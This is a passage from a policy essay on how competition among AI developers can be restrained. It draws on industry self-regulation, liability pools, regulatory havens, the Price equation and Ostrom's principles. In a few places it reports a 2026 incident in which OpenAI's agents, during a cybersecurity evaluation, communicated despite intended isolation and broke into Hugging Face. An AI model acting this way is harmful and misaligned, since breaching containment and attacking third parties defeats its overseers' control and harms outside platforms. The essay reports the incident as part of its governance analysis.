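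Several new reactor companies, however, have hesitated to join. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors belongs to INPO's programme for suppliers. Others say they may join later or that INPO's methods need adapting to small reactors. Most have never built a reactor, so they have yet to see the savings, and they are competing to build early.

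The chemical industry tried to regulate itself without the backing of a regulator. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American public blamed the whole industry. The share with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the main trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but set no targets for emissions. It let companies assess themselves and did not require outside checks. The association had expelled no members by the time of King and Lenox's study.

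King and Lenox tracked 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than other companies, and they reduced their relative emissions more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme didn't help its members improve than that it made them worse. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have put more pressure on companies outside it.

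They explain the failure by the kind of loss the companies shared. Overfishing harms the fishermen themselves, but pollution harmed chemical companies only through their reputation, which a trade association can protect by changing public perceptions as well as by reducing pollution. The oil industry had a similar choice. The oil spill commission found that the industry's trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, had long resisted a rule requiring companies to have a complete system for managing safety. The government adopted the rule only after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. Competitors who share a reputation can thus work together to resist regulation as well as to prevent accidents.

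Responsible Care later added outside verification and a procedure for disciplining members. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, that these changes seem to have improved results.

### Who paid for the Hugging Face break-in?

An incident in July 2026 tested whether AI developers stand or fall together. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

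The clearest legal consequence has affected only OpenAI. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times reported that month. Neither OpenAI nor its main competitors stopped releasing new models that autumn. Competitors could profit from such an incident if customers moved to them.

The break-in may have had some consequences for the whole industry. In September several developers' leaders called for slower development, and six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The timing does not prove that the break-in led to either. According to Gan, the accord commits each company to internal safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord is stronger than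 the original Responsible Care because it requires outside auditing, but it has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. It therefore burdens the signatories too little to be an example of a serious shared loss.

A lawsuit filed on 12 November treats developers more plainly as one group, since all five defendants would lose if it succeeded. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported in November that the suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

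But this kind of shared loss gives a developer little reason to be careful. The suit targets the development of advanced models as such, so a developer could not have escaped it just by testing its models more thoroughly. In the example of the five developers, only the one percentage point of risk that a company adds itself affects its decision. A threat that does not depend on its conduct gives it a reason to join its rivals in fighting the case. If the court did stop all five, the order itself would slow them down and, like Gan's common rule, prevent any of them from getting ahead of the others.

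### Could developers be given a common fate?

Governments or the companies could try to tie developers' interests together more closely. Pooled liability would make every developer pay for damage that any one of them causes. Suppose racing adds a 1% chance of an accident that does 1,000 of damage to outsiders, and each of the five developers is worth 500.

| Who pays for the damage | Expected cost to the racer | Expected cost to each rival |
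|---|---|---|
| The racer alone, up to its full value of 500 | 5 | 0 |
| All five equally, 200 each | 2 | 2 |
| The racer pays 500, then the other four pay 125 each | 5 | 1.25 |

Equal sharing compensates the victims in full, but it cuts the racer's incentive to be careful by more than half. It also gives the four rivals a reason to spend up to 8 between them on stopping the racer, and policing in Frank's model requires this kind of common stake. The layered arrangement in the last row also compensates the victims in full, but without weakening the racer's incentive. It resembles the Price–Anderson Act, under which a nuclear plant's own insurance pays first. Either kind of pool needs inspections so that rivals can find out about a danger and stop it.

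A mutual insurer, which its members own, could carry out the inspections and charge careless developers more. In the original example, racing is worth 5 to a developer after subtracting its own expected loss, so charging racers over 5 more than other developers would remove the incentive to race. Setting that premium would be difficult because insurers usually work from records of past losses, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. A disaster that harmed every member at once could also bankrupt the insurer. And unless the law made insurance compulsory, the companies with the most dangerous plans could go without it.

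Shared ownership would reduce the gain from racing. Suppose the owners of the five developers exchanged shares until each held 10% of every rival and 60% of its own company. The owner of a developer that raced would keep only 6 of the 10 that racing brings and would lose 1 through its holdings in the four rivals. The remaining 5 would just equal the expected loss from disaster, so any larger exchange would make racing a net loss. Existing ownership links are weaker and often run in one direction. Google's investment in Anthropic, for instance, gives Anthropic no stake in Google's success.

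Such an exchange may conflict with competition law because it would discourage developers from winning customers from a rival by any means, including lower prices and better products. US law prohibits acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition, and a deal among the leading developers would be an obvious candidate for prohibition. Agreements on safety are more likely to be allowed. Gan notes that the US Department of Justice judges qualifying joint ventures and work on standards by a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Even so, the accord's provision for regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and King and Lenox observe that antitrust rules often limit how far an association can punish its members. Having a public regulator impose the penalties avoids much of this difficulty.

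Developers could also share gains by publishing their research. In Gan's model, if all of them published every finding immediately, nobody could get ahead and they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late or keep their best results secret, and foreign competitors could use whatever they released. Publication would also help people who want to misuse the technology.

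Even a complete merger would leave the public at risk. Merged interests restrain the cells of a body towards one another, but they do not protect other animals from that body. Similarly, a single owner of all five developers would have no reason to race against itself, but it would still accept risks to the public whenever it expected to gain more than it lost. Merged interests would therefore reduce racing, as the second inference holds, but the inference fails if it relies on developers already having such interests or on the public being safe if they did. For dangers that insurers can assess, layered liability with compulsory insurance and independent inspection could give developers a stake in one another's safety without merging their businesses.

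## What changes when a developer can leave?

Compulsory insurance and inspections restrain a developer only if it cannot avoid them by moving. Rönn fears regulatory havens, and from this he draws the fifth inference, that an authority must cover every competitor. The parts of an organism, by contrast, can hardly ever leave it, and some biologists think organisms could not have evolved if their parts had been free to leave.

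### Closed groups and lifetime commitment

In a closed group, members cannot leave to reproduce elsewhere, and no new lineages join after the founding. In his 2022 book, Boomsma argues that only closed groups ever became organisms or insect colonies with permanent castes, which he treats as equivalent to organisms. Groups whose members can mate with outsiders remain what he calls societies, however complex they become.

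As Bourke explains, the argument depends on the founding pair staying together for life. The pair is the egg and sperm genomes in an animal's body, and the queen and her only mate in an insect colony. If the queen never takes another mate, a worker remains equally related to her siblings and her own offspring (0.5) for as long as the queen lives. If the queen took a second mate, her later young would be the worker's half-siblings, related by only 0.25. A worker who gave up 2 offspring would then have to raise more than 4 half-siblings, instead of more than 2 full siblings, to pass on more of her genes. Giving up reproduction permanently is therefore safe only if the founding pair stays together for life.

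AI developers form an open group because new companies keep appearing and existing ones can move. If Boomsma is right, they are at best a society and will not become anything like a body.

Bourke doubts that groups had to be closed from the start. A worker that loses the ability to mate can no longer bring in outside genes, so the loss helps to close the group. The chance of one day replacing the queen may have made it worthwhile for early workers to stay. As colonies grew, each worker's chance of succeeding the queen shrank, and so did the value of remaining able to breed. Some workers still leave their colony to produce males in another.

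The disagreement affects what the analogy implies for governance. It is too late to close the AI industry at its founding. If Bourke is right, though, a group can close gradually as leaving becomes less attractive, and governments can influence how attractive leaving is.

### Cancers that outlive their hosts

An ordinary tumour cannot leave the body it exploits, so it dies when it kills its host. *Genome Sequencing and Analysis of the Tasmanian Devil and Its Transmissible Cancer* describes an exception, a facial tumour that has outlived the devil in which it arose. Its cells pass between devils through bites. The tumour has reduced some local populations by as much as 80%, according to *Transcriptomics of mussel transmissible cancer MtrBTN2 suggests accumulation of multiple cancer traits*. A dog tumour that spreads mainly through mating is more than 4,000 years old. *A Sixth Modality of Infectious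 Disease* reports that it is a single lineage of cells and infects dogs in at least 90 countries.

Biologists have found such cancers in only these two vertebrate species. To spread, a tumour needs a route from one animal to the next, and its cells must survive the new host's immune system. Even the dog tumour depends on its hosts. It has repeatedly taken mitochondria from them, probably because its own accumulate harmful mutations.

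A developer that wants to escape a rule by moving needs a place that will accept it, and it may still depend on customers or suppliers in the place it left. How far it can escape the rule depends on what it has to move.

### What a developer can move

The times and costs below are rough.

| What moves | Time needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Months | Lawyers, taxes and shareholders' approval |
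| Staff | Months | Visas, and the loss of people who refuse to go |
| A training run | Weeks, if enough chips are free elsewhere | Renting scarce computing power |
| A large data centre | Often more than a year | Tens of billions of dollars |
| Sales | A day to stop them | All revenue from that market |

A company can easily change its legal seat because little else has to change. In June 2024, less than five months after a Delaware court cancelled Elon Musk's pay package, the carmaker Tesla moved its seat from Delaware to Texas without moving its factories.

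Data centres are the hardest asset to move. Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, estimated in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt site costs $50–60 billion, with about $35 billion of that going to Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research group, put the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts in September 2026, so replacing it would cost around $50 billion at Huang's prices. A developer could move the chips to a new building, but they lose value quickly. If $35 billion of chips stay useful for five years, each month in transit wastes almost $600 million. Export controls also limit which countries may receive the most advanced chips.

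Developers can build data centres quickly when power is available. In 2024 xAI got its first Colossus site running in 122 days by using an empty factory in Memphis and bringing in gas turbines. But a developer can escape a rule on training without moving a data centre. It can rent computing abroad to train its next model and keep using the old site to serve customers.

### A rule on training and a rule on sales

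Suppose a safety rule costs a company $3 million a year, moving its training abroad would cost $1 million a year, and the company earns $10 million a year in its home market. If the rule applies to models trained in the country, the company saves $2 million a year by moving. If the rule applies to models sold there, the company can avoid it only by giving up the home market, so it does better to comply.

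| Company's choice | Rule on training in the country | Rule on sales in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and comply | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Move training, keep selling | 10 − 1 = **9** | 10 − 1 − 3 = 6 |
| Stop selling | 0 | 0 |

If a country regulates how AI models are trained within its borders, the company moves away, and the country loses the jobs without getting safer models. The company stays and complies if the rule instead covers models sold in the country, because it would have to comply wherever it trained them.

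If a rule on training costs the company more than 1, which is what moving would cost, the company will move. It will comply with a rule on sales unless the rule costs more than 10, which is what it earns from the market. Governments of large markets can therefore impose much stricter sales rules than governments of small ones. If the company earned only 2 from its home market, it would stop selling there rather than pay 3 to comply.

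A company can also withdraw a single product. If most of the cost came from one feature that earned little, the company would withhold it and keep selling the rest.

### Threats, withheld products and one departure

Companies have talked about leaving more often than they have left. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*). Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave (DW, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*). Altman had said he expected the EU to soften the draft, so he may have meant his remark about leaving to influence the negotiations.

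OpenAI's leaders reportedly discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the company's change to a for-profit structure, though a spokesperson denied any concrete plans (The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*). In October 2025 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that he had secured several concessions, including OpenAI's commitment to remain in California (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). The state could bargain because it oversees charities, and a charity controlled OpenAI.

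OpenAI has since moved closer to California's position on regulation. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53, an AI safety law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Developers withhold products from a market more often than they leave it. Google launched AI Overviews, which answer searches with generated text, in the United States in May 2024, but the feature didn't reach the first EU countries until March 2025. CEPA, a policy institute, notes that Google, Apple and Meta cited several EU laws to explain such delays, while many European policymakers suspected the companies of making a political point. In June 2026 Apple said it would not bring its new Siri AI to iPhones and iPads in the EU and gave no date for a later release, though it went on selling the devices there. *For the second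 time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Figueiredo, 2026), a study by the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Of these models, 11% reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7% in the UK. GovAI traced most of the regulatory delays to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. But the period ended before the EU could enforce the Act's rules on such models, so the study provides little evidence of how companies will respond to those rules.

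The clearest case of a company leaving is Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents. It is not a frontier developer, but its case shows how little a company may achieve by moving its legal seat. Manus began in China and became famous in March 2025. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* that foreign investors are easier to attract there, and Caixin Global (2026) also mentions American pressure. In December, Meta bought the company for $2 billion.

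China then showed that it could still control the company. In March 2026 it barred two of the founders from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On 27 April it ordered the parties to reverse the sale. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that China had never before used its foreign-investment review to undo a completed deal. The one-sentence order named the Manus "project" rather than any legal entity, so it didn't matter where the company was registered.

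Meta did not contest the order, and Singapore did not object. A Singaporean minister said that a company's home government decides whether the company may relocate (China Economic Review, *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal*, 2026).

By October, Manus had raised more than $500 million, mostly from Chinese investors, who had also bought back Meta's shares. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) adds that China had lifted the travel bans and that all 17 jobs the company was advertising were in Beijing. Manus still had its overseas headquarters in Singapore, but its ownership and hiring had moved back towards China.

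The case shows that a developer can't escape a government just by moving its headquarters if that government can still detain the founders at the border and the buyer has business to lose in the country. Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, which may help explain why it gave in. But China wanted to keep a valuable technology rather than enforce a safety rule, and it used a power over the founders that a democracy would find hard to justify, so the case doesn't show that any government could bring back a developer that fled its safety rules.

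### Do strict rules drive companies away?

Economists have studied this question for decades in the case of pollution. The pollution haven hypothesis predicts that dirty industries will move to countries with weak environmental rules. Early studies found little evidence of this, partly because they averaged over industries that differ greatly in how easily they can move.

Later studies did find an effect. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) examined US trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986 and found that net imports grew most in the industries whose pollution control costs had risen most. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) found that regulation affects trade more in industries that can relocate easily. The most heavily polluting industries tend to be the least mobile, which helps explain why so few of them had moved.

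AI training is easier to relocate than steelmaking, because a trained model can be sent across borders over a cable at almost no cost. On this evidence, a costly rule that applied only to where models are trained would probably drive some training abroad. Existing data centres would slow the move, but companies choose sites for new ones every year.

Strict rules can also spread. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012, after observing that companies often apply EU standards worldwide even where no law requires it. She gives five conditions: a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, strict standards, a regulated target that cannot easily move, and a product that is expensive to make in different versions. Consumers meet the fourth condition because they rarely emigrate to get a product, whereas capital can leave.

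Only some AI rules meet the fifth condition. A company will follow an EU rule everywhere if following it outside Europe costs less than making a separate version for Europe. Otherwise, only Europeans will get the safer version. A rule on how a company trains a model is likely to spread, because a separate version would often require a second training run. A rule on a feature is unlikely to spread, because the company can switch the feature off for users in Europe, as Apple did.

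Privacy policies show both patterns. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI providers' policies mention only a few jurisdictions, mainly the EU. But Meta, rather than changing its practice everywhere, wrote a clause in the terms for its AI tools telling users not to upload images of Illinois or Texas residents without legal authorisation.

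The effect also depends on whether companies expect the rules to last. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) warned in January that announcing strict rules and then delaying them would damage the EU's credibility. In July the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. A company that expects another delay has less reason to redesign its products.

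### Exclusion as a sanction

Governments can also shut a developer out of their market. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to restrict a model's access to the EU market and to fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU would lose far more from being shut out than from a fine of 3% of its turnover.

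Threatening to exclude a company from a market works better than excluding it. A company that has lost a market has nothing more to lose there, so the rules on sales no longer influence it. People in that market also lose the product, so a government is reluctant to ban one that hospitals and businesses rely on. Similarly, in Frank's model, expelling a cheat is worthwhile only if the remaining members gain enough afterwards.

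Cutting off chips can do more, because it affects what a developer can build as well as where it can sell. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and few developers could replace Nvidia, TSMC or ASML within a few years. A cloud provider can also stop renting computing power to a customer at short notice.

US export controls have made advanced chips scarcer in China, but DeepSeek still released R1, a model close to the American frontier, in January 2025. The controls also gave China a strong reason to develop its own chips. If it succeeds, the United States will have less influence over Chinese developers than it had before the controls. A government that restricts supplies as a sanction today may therefore make the same sanction less effective in later, more important cases.

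Exclusion can also target careful developers. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a term officials had previously used only for businesses with ties to enemy states (CFG, *Enforcement Spotlight*, 2026). A federal judge later blocked the move. Because a government may try to exclude a developer for limiting how others use its models, any power to exclude needs clear grounds and court review.

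### How wide must the coverage be?

Taken literally, the fifth inference is too strong. An authority does not need to cover every country if each developer depends on something inside the countries it does cover. Suppose a rule costs every developer 3 a year. A group of countries with little more than a tenth of the world market could bind a developer that earns 30 evenly across the world, because leaving those countries would lose it more than 3. But a group with nine-tenths of the market could not bind a developer that sells only in the remaining tenth. The number of countries in a group, or their share of the world economy, is therefore a poor guide to whether a rule will work. For example, the United States and China, where most frontier developers have their main operations, have not signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

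A developer outside the rule also puts pressure on those inside it. It saves 3 a year, which it can use to take customers from them in countries without the rule, and they will then ask their governments to relax the rule. How serious this becomes depends on whether the outsider can reach the frontier. Unlike a tumour, which can feed on the body it attacks, a developer without access to advanced chips may fall too far behind to matter.

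Rules on sales have another gap, because some dangers arise before a company sells anything. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. A government can close part of this gap by making access to its market depend on what a company does elsewhere. The United States already does this with medicines by inspecting foreign factories and refusing imports from those that fail. The AI Act may work similarly. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act can apply to models that a company never releases to the public.

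Where a developer is legally based is therefore a poor basis for a rule, and where it trains its models is only slightly better. A developer would find it much harder to do without large consumer markets or a supply of advanced chips. But these give other governments little leverage over a developer with a large home market and domestic chips, as some Chinese companies may soon have. Only the Chinese government could restrain those companies, so a rule that covered them would need its agreement.

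Control over markets and chips also has to come before a developer publishes a model's weights. After that, anyone can copy the file to another country within hours, and no sanction against the developer will remove those copies.

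## What changes when developers choose their strategies deliberately?

People in a company can foresee the results of an action and choose accordingly, which no gene or cell can do. A company that moves abroad to escape a rule has usually compared the costs first, unlike a tumour cell that passes from one animal to another. Economists were arguing about how much this foresight matters long before anyone applied evolution to AI.

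### Alchian and Penrose on the selection of firms

Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that most economic models assume firms maximise profits with full knowledge of their technology and prices. Alchian (1950) dropped this assumption in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. When the future is uncertain, each action has a range of possible outcomes, so nobody can know which action will bring the highest profit. The market still selects firms that make profits and eliminates those that make losses, whatever reasoning led to those results.

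Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving, although no traveller chose a road for its petrol. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic will move too, because travellers stranded on that road can start again while those on the old road run out of fuel.

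Alchian then adds deliberate behaviour to the model. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and some copy badly and find something better by accident. Imitation, innovation and positive profits correspond to heredity, mutation and natural selection. Alchian argues that an economist can predict which kinds of firm will prevail without assuming that people plan, though he does not deny that they do.

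He also warns against inferring skill from survival. If a million pairs of Parisians tossed coins, and each pair stopped once the player who first fell behind had caught up, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years of eight-hour days. There are only a handful of frontier developers, with about a decade of history, so the survival of a careful or a careless one is weak evidence of whether its approach to safety helped it.

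The economist Edith Penrose attacked this use of biology in 1952. She argued that an analogy explains something only if there is reason to think the two processes have enough in common. Firms grow because people seek profits, and a theory that leaves out their motives omits the main cause. She added that biological language gives the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness' and even inevitability", and quoted John D. Rockefeller's comparison of a large business to a prize rose that needs the surrounding buds cut away. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, argues that her objection was partly political, since she associated such analogies with the defence of unregulated capitalism. Late in life, Penrose told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion.

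Alchian's method is useful for AI because it does not depend on what executives intend. If careless developers grow faster under a given set of rules, the industry will become more careless even if every executive cares about safety. But the travellers in his example have no say in where the petrol goes, while AI developers try to influence the rules and subsidies that determine which of them prosper. A model that treats those conditions as given leaves out that influence. Penrose's remark about inevitability also applies to AI, since a company that calls the race a law of nature excuses its own part in it.

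### Accepting a loss now for a gain later

In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, the philosopher Jon Elster explains more exactly what planning adds. He describes natural selection as a machine that receives small random mutations and accepts each one only if it immediately improves reproduction. The mutations are random in that useful ones are no more likely to occur when the organism needs them. Elster compares them to misprints. Breaking the typesetter's glasses will produce more misprints, but nothing will selectively produce those that correct the author's factual errors.

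Such a machine climbs until every available step leads down, and then it stops, even if a much higher peak lies nearby. Unlike people, it cannot turn down an improvement to keep a better one within reach, which Elster calls waiting, or accept a change for the worse because a large gain will follow.

Suppose a developer earns 10 a year. Joining a shared inspection scheme would lower this to 8 for two years, then raise it to 13 as customers came to trust the industry. Selection on each year's results would eliminate the scheme in the first year, when earnings fall. A developer that planned ten years ahead would join, because it would earn 2 × 8 + 8 × 13 = 120 instead of 100.

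Elster allows that organisms sometimes cross a valley by luck when their environment changes, and that a duplicated gene can lose its function and later mutate into something better than the original. But he argues that biologists should not presume that natural selection has found the highest peak, whereas a person's failure to look beyond the nearest one needs explaining.

Alchian was less confident about companies. He compared a firm that improves by trial and error to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can reach the top of one rock but may have to climb down to get to the top of the mound. When conditions keep changing, the firm cannot tell whether its last move helped.

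AI developers have shown that they can accept short-term losses for long-term gains. OpenAI and Anthropic spent more than they earned for years, and investors covered the difference because they expected a share of later profits. But the benefits of restraint go largely to rivals and the public. Foresight alone therefore makes a developer better at pursuing its own long-term interest, which may mean racing harder.

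### Selection and choice in one equation

The Price equation can separate the effects of selection among developers from the effects of what each one decides. In the example of the twenty microbes, it divided a change into a between-group and a within-group part. For developers it takes this form:

Δz̄ = Σ Δqᵢ zᵢ + Σ qᵢ′ Δzᵢ

The change in the industry's average equals the effect of some developers growing faster than others, plus the effect of changes inside each developer.

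| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| zᵢ | Share of its computing that developer i spends on safety |
| z̄ | Industry average, counting each developer in proportion to its computing |
| qᵢ and qᵢ′ | Developer i's share of the industry's computing, before and after |
| Δ | Change over the period |
| Σ | Sum over all developers |

Suppose two developers have 100 units of computing each. One spends 20% on safety and the other 10%, so the average is 15%. The less careful developer then doubles in size while the other stands still, which changes their shares from a half each to a third for the careful one and two-thirds for its rival. The selection term is

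(1/3 − 1/2) × 20 + (2/3 − 1/2) × 10 = −1.7

| What the developers do | Selection | Change inside developers | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their old practice | −1.7 | 0 | 13.3% |
| Both add 5 points under a common rule | −1.7 | +5 | 18.3% |
| The careful one cuts its share to 10% | −1.7 | −3.3 | 10% |

A modest common rule more than offsets a doubling by the less careful company. If the careful company decides to copy its rival, that does twice as much damage as the doubling. Selection can only favour practices that some developer already has, so it could never push the average below 10%, whereas developers can decide to spend 30% or nothing.

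The equation does not identify causes. The selection term is −1.7 whether the less careful developer doubled because it saved money on safety or because it had a better product. The average may also be the wrong measure. Total computing spent on safety rises from 30 units to 40 even if no developer changes its practices. The situation has improved if the danger depends on the absolute amount of safety research, but worsened if it depends on whether that research keeps up with the size of the models.

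The two terms can also influence each other. A developer that expects to fall behind may cut its safety work before it does. The whole decline in safety work then appears in the second term, although fear of selection caused it.

### Promises, agreements and monitors

Because developers can plan, they can make promises that depend on what others do. In the earlier example of five developers, racing always left a developer 5 better off than holding back, but each was 25 worse off when all five raced than when none did. A developer could promise to hold back only if the other four did, with little risk, because it could still race if anyone refused.

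Requiring everyone to join makes such an agreement fragile. If each of the five developers is 90% likely to sign, the chance that all do is only 59%, while the chance that at least four do is 92%. If four signed, the outsider would take 2.5 from each member and add an expected loss of 5. Each member would then be 7.5 worse off than if nobody raced, but still much better off than with the loss of 25 in a full race. The outsider would be 5 better off than if nobody raced, so each developer would like to be the one that stays out.

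Members would also gain 5 by secretly breaking the agreement. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 10 to make cheating unprofitable. The developers could pay for those inspectors in advance, since avoiding a full race is worth up to 25 to each of them.

Communities have built such arrangements for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule recorded in 1517 let each villager send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check this, and the official who fined violators kept half of each fine. Ostrom drew on many such cases to identify eight principles that long-lasting arrangements tend to share. The right-hand column applies them to AI developers.

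| Ostrom's principle | Possible counterpart among developers |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | A definition of which companies and models the agreement covers |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Larger developers pay more towards inspections |
| Members can take part in changing the rules | Smaller developers also have a vote |
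| Monitors who are members or answer to them | Inspectors with access to training and test records |
| Sanctions that start small and increase | A warning, then a fine, then a delayed release |
| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | An arbitrator who can rule on a disputed test within days |
| Outside authorities accept the group's right to organise | Competition authorities permit the agreement |
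| Several layers of organisation for larger systems | Company, national and international bodies with separate tasks |

The biologist David Sloan Wilson, Ostrom and Michael Cox extended the principles beyond natural resources in *Generalizing the Core Design Principles for the Efficacy of Groups* (2013). They argue that the principles work by limiting what members can gain at one another's expense, as happens in a major transition, and that nearly any group with a common purpose could use them. An earlier review of 91 studies, by Cox and others, largely supported the principles for natural resources. The evidence for other kinds of groups is thinner. It includes a school programme in Binghamton, New York, whose pupils had been failing and then did much better than a comparison group. The programme also added a relaxed atmosphere and frequent small rewards, so the effect of the eight principles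 alone is unclear.

Borrowing rules in this way partly avoids the one-planet problem. Natural selection would need many AI industries to produce rules that work, but people can study thousands of fisheries and pastures and try the rules that worked there on the one AI industry that exists.

Ostrom's villagers would have gone hungry themselves if they had ruined the pasture, whereas much of the harm from AI would fall on people other than its developers. Applied to developers, her principle on changing the rules would have to give the public a say too, because many more people would bear the risk than would sign the agreement.

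### Rules foreseen and commitments rewritten

The ability to plan also helps developers avoid restraint. A tumour can evolve resistance to a drug only after the drug has begun to kill its cells, but a company can oppose a rule while legislators are still drafting it. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict state AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group supporting candidates who want more regulation. Political spending can therefore push for weaker or stronger regulation, depending on what the companies with money want.

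Developers can also rewrite the rules they set for themselves. By 2025, several of their published safety frameworks had clauses that made a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals did.

| Framework | How it depends on other developers |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones |
| Meta, February 2025 | A risk counts as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so what other models can already do matters |
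| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It no longer promises to stop training on its own if its safeguards fall behind, and separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do |

Anthropic's revision was the largest, because its original 2023 policy had included a commitment to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. The new policy still provides for delay if Anthropic believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In the Price equation, this counts as a change within a developer. Competition had not eliminated Anthropic, which was growing at the time, but the prospect of falling behind influenced its decision.

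Not every revision weakened a framework. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a tracked category of risk. The timing of a revision can matter as much as its direction. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders it promised to secure its models against, about a week before it released the first model covered by that security standard. The change may have been reasonable, but a company that can revise a standard just before it takes effect is only loosely bound by it.

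Conditional clauses have a good justification, since one company's restraint may no longer protect anyone once a rival has released a dangerous system. But if many companies adopt them, one careless developer could lead the rest to lower their safeguards. Suppose five developers have safeguards that rate 9, 8, 8, 7 and 3 out of 10, and each of the four careful ones may drop to one point above the least careful rival. All four could end up at 4. If they could lower their safeguards only after most of their rivals had done so, the careless developer alone would not be enough to let them do it.

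OpenAI's clause offers some protection against this. The company promises to confirm that the risks have really changed, announce any adjustment, check that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their frameworks and justify significant changes within 30 days, which makes a retreat visible but does not prevent it.

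### Breeders, ecosystems and companies

A debate about AI systems has revived the question of how far conscious choice changes selection. *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, asks when AI systems will be able to undergo Darwinian evolution. Szathmáry wrote the standard book on major evolutionary transitions with John Maynard Smith. The paper contrasts "breeder" conditions, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" conditions, in which selection arises in an open environment.

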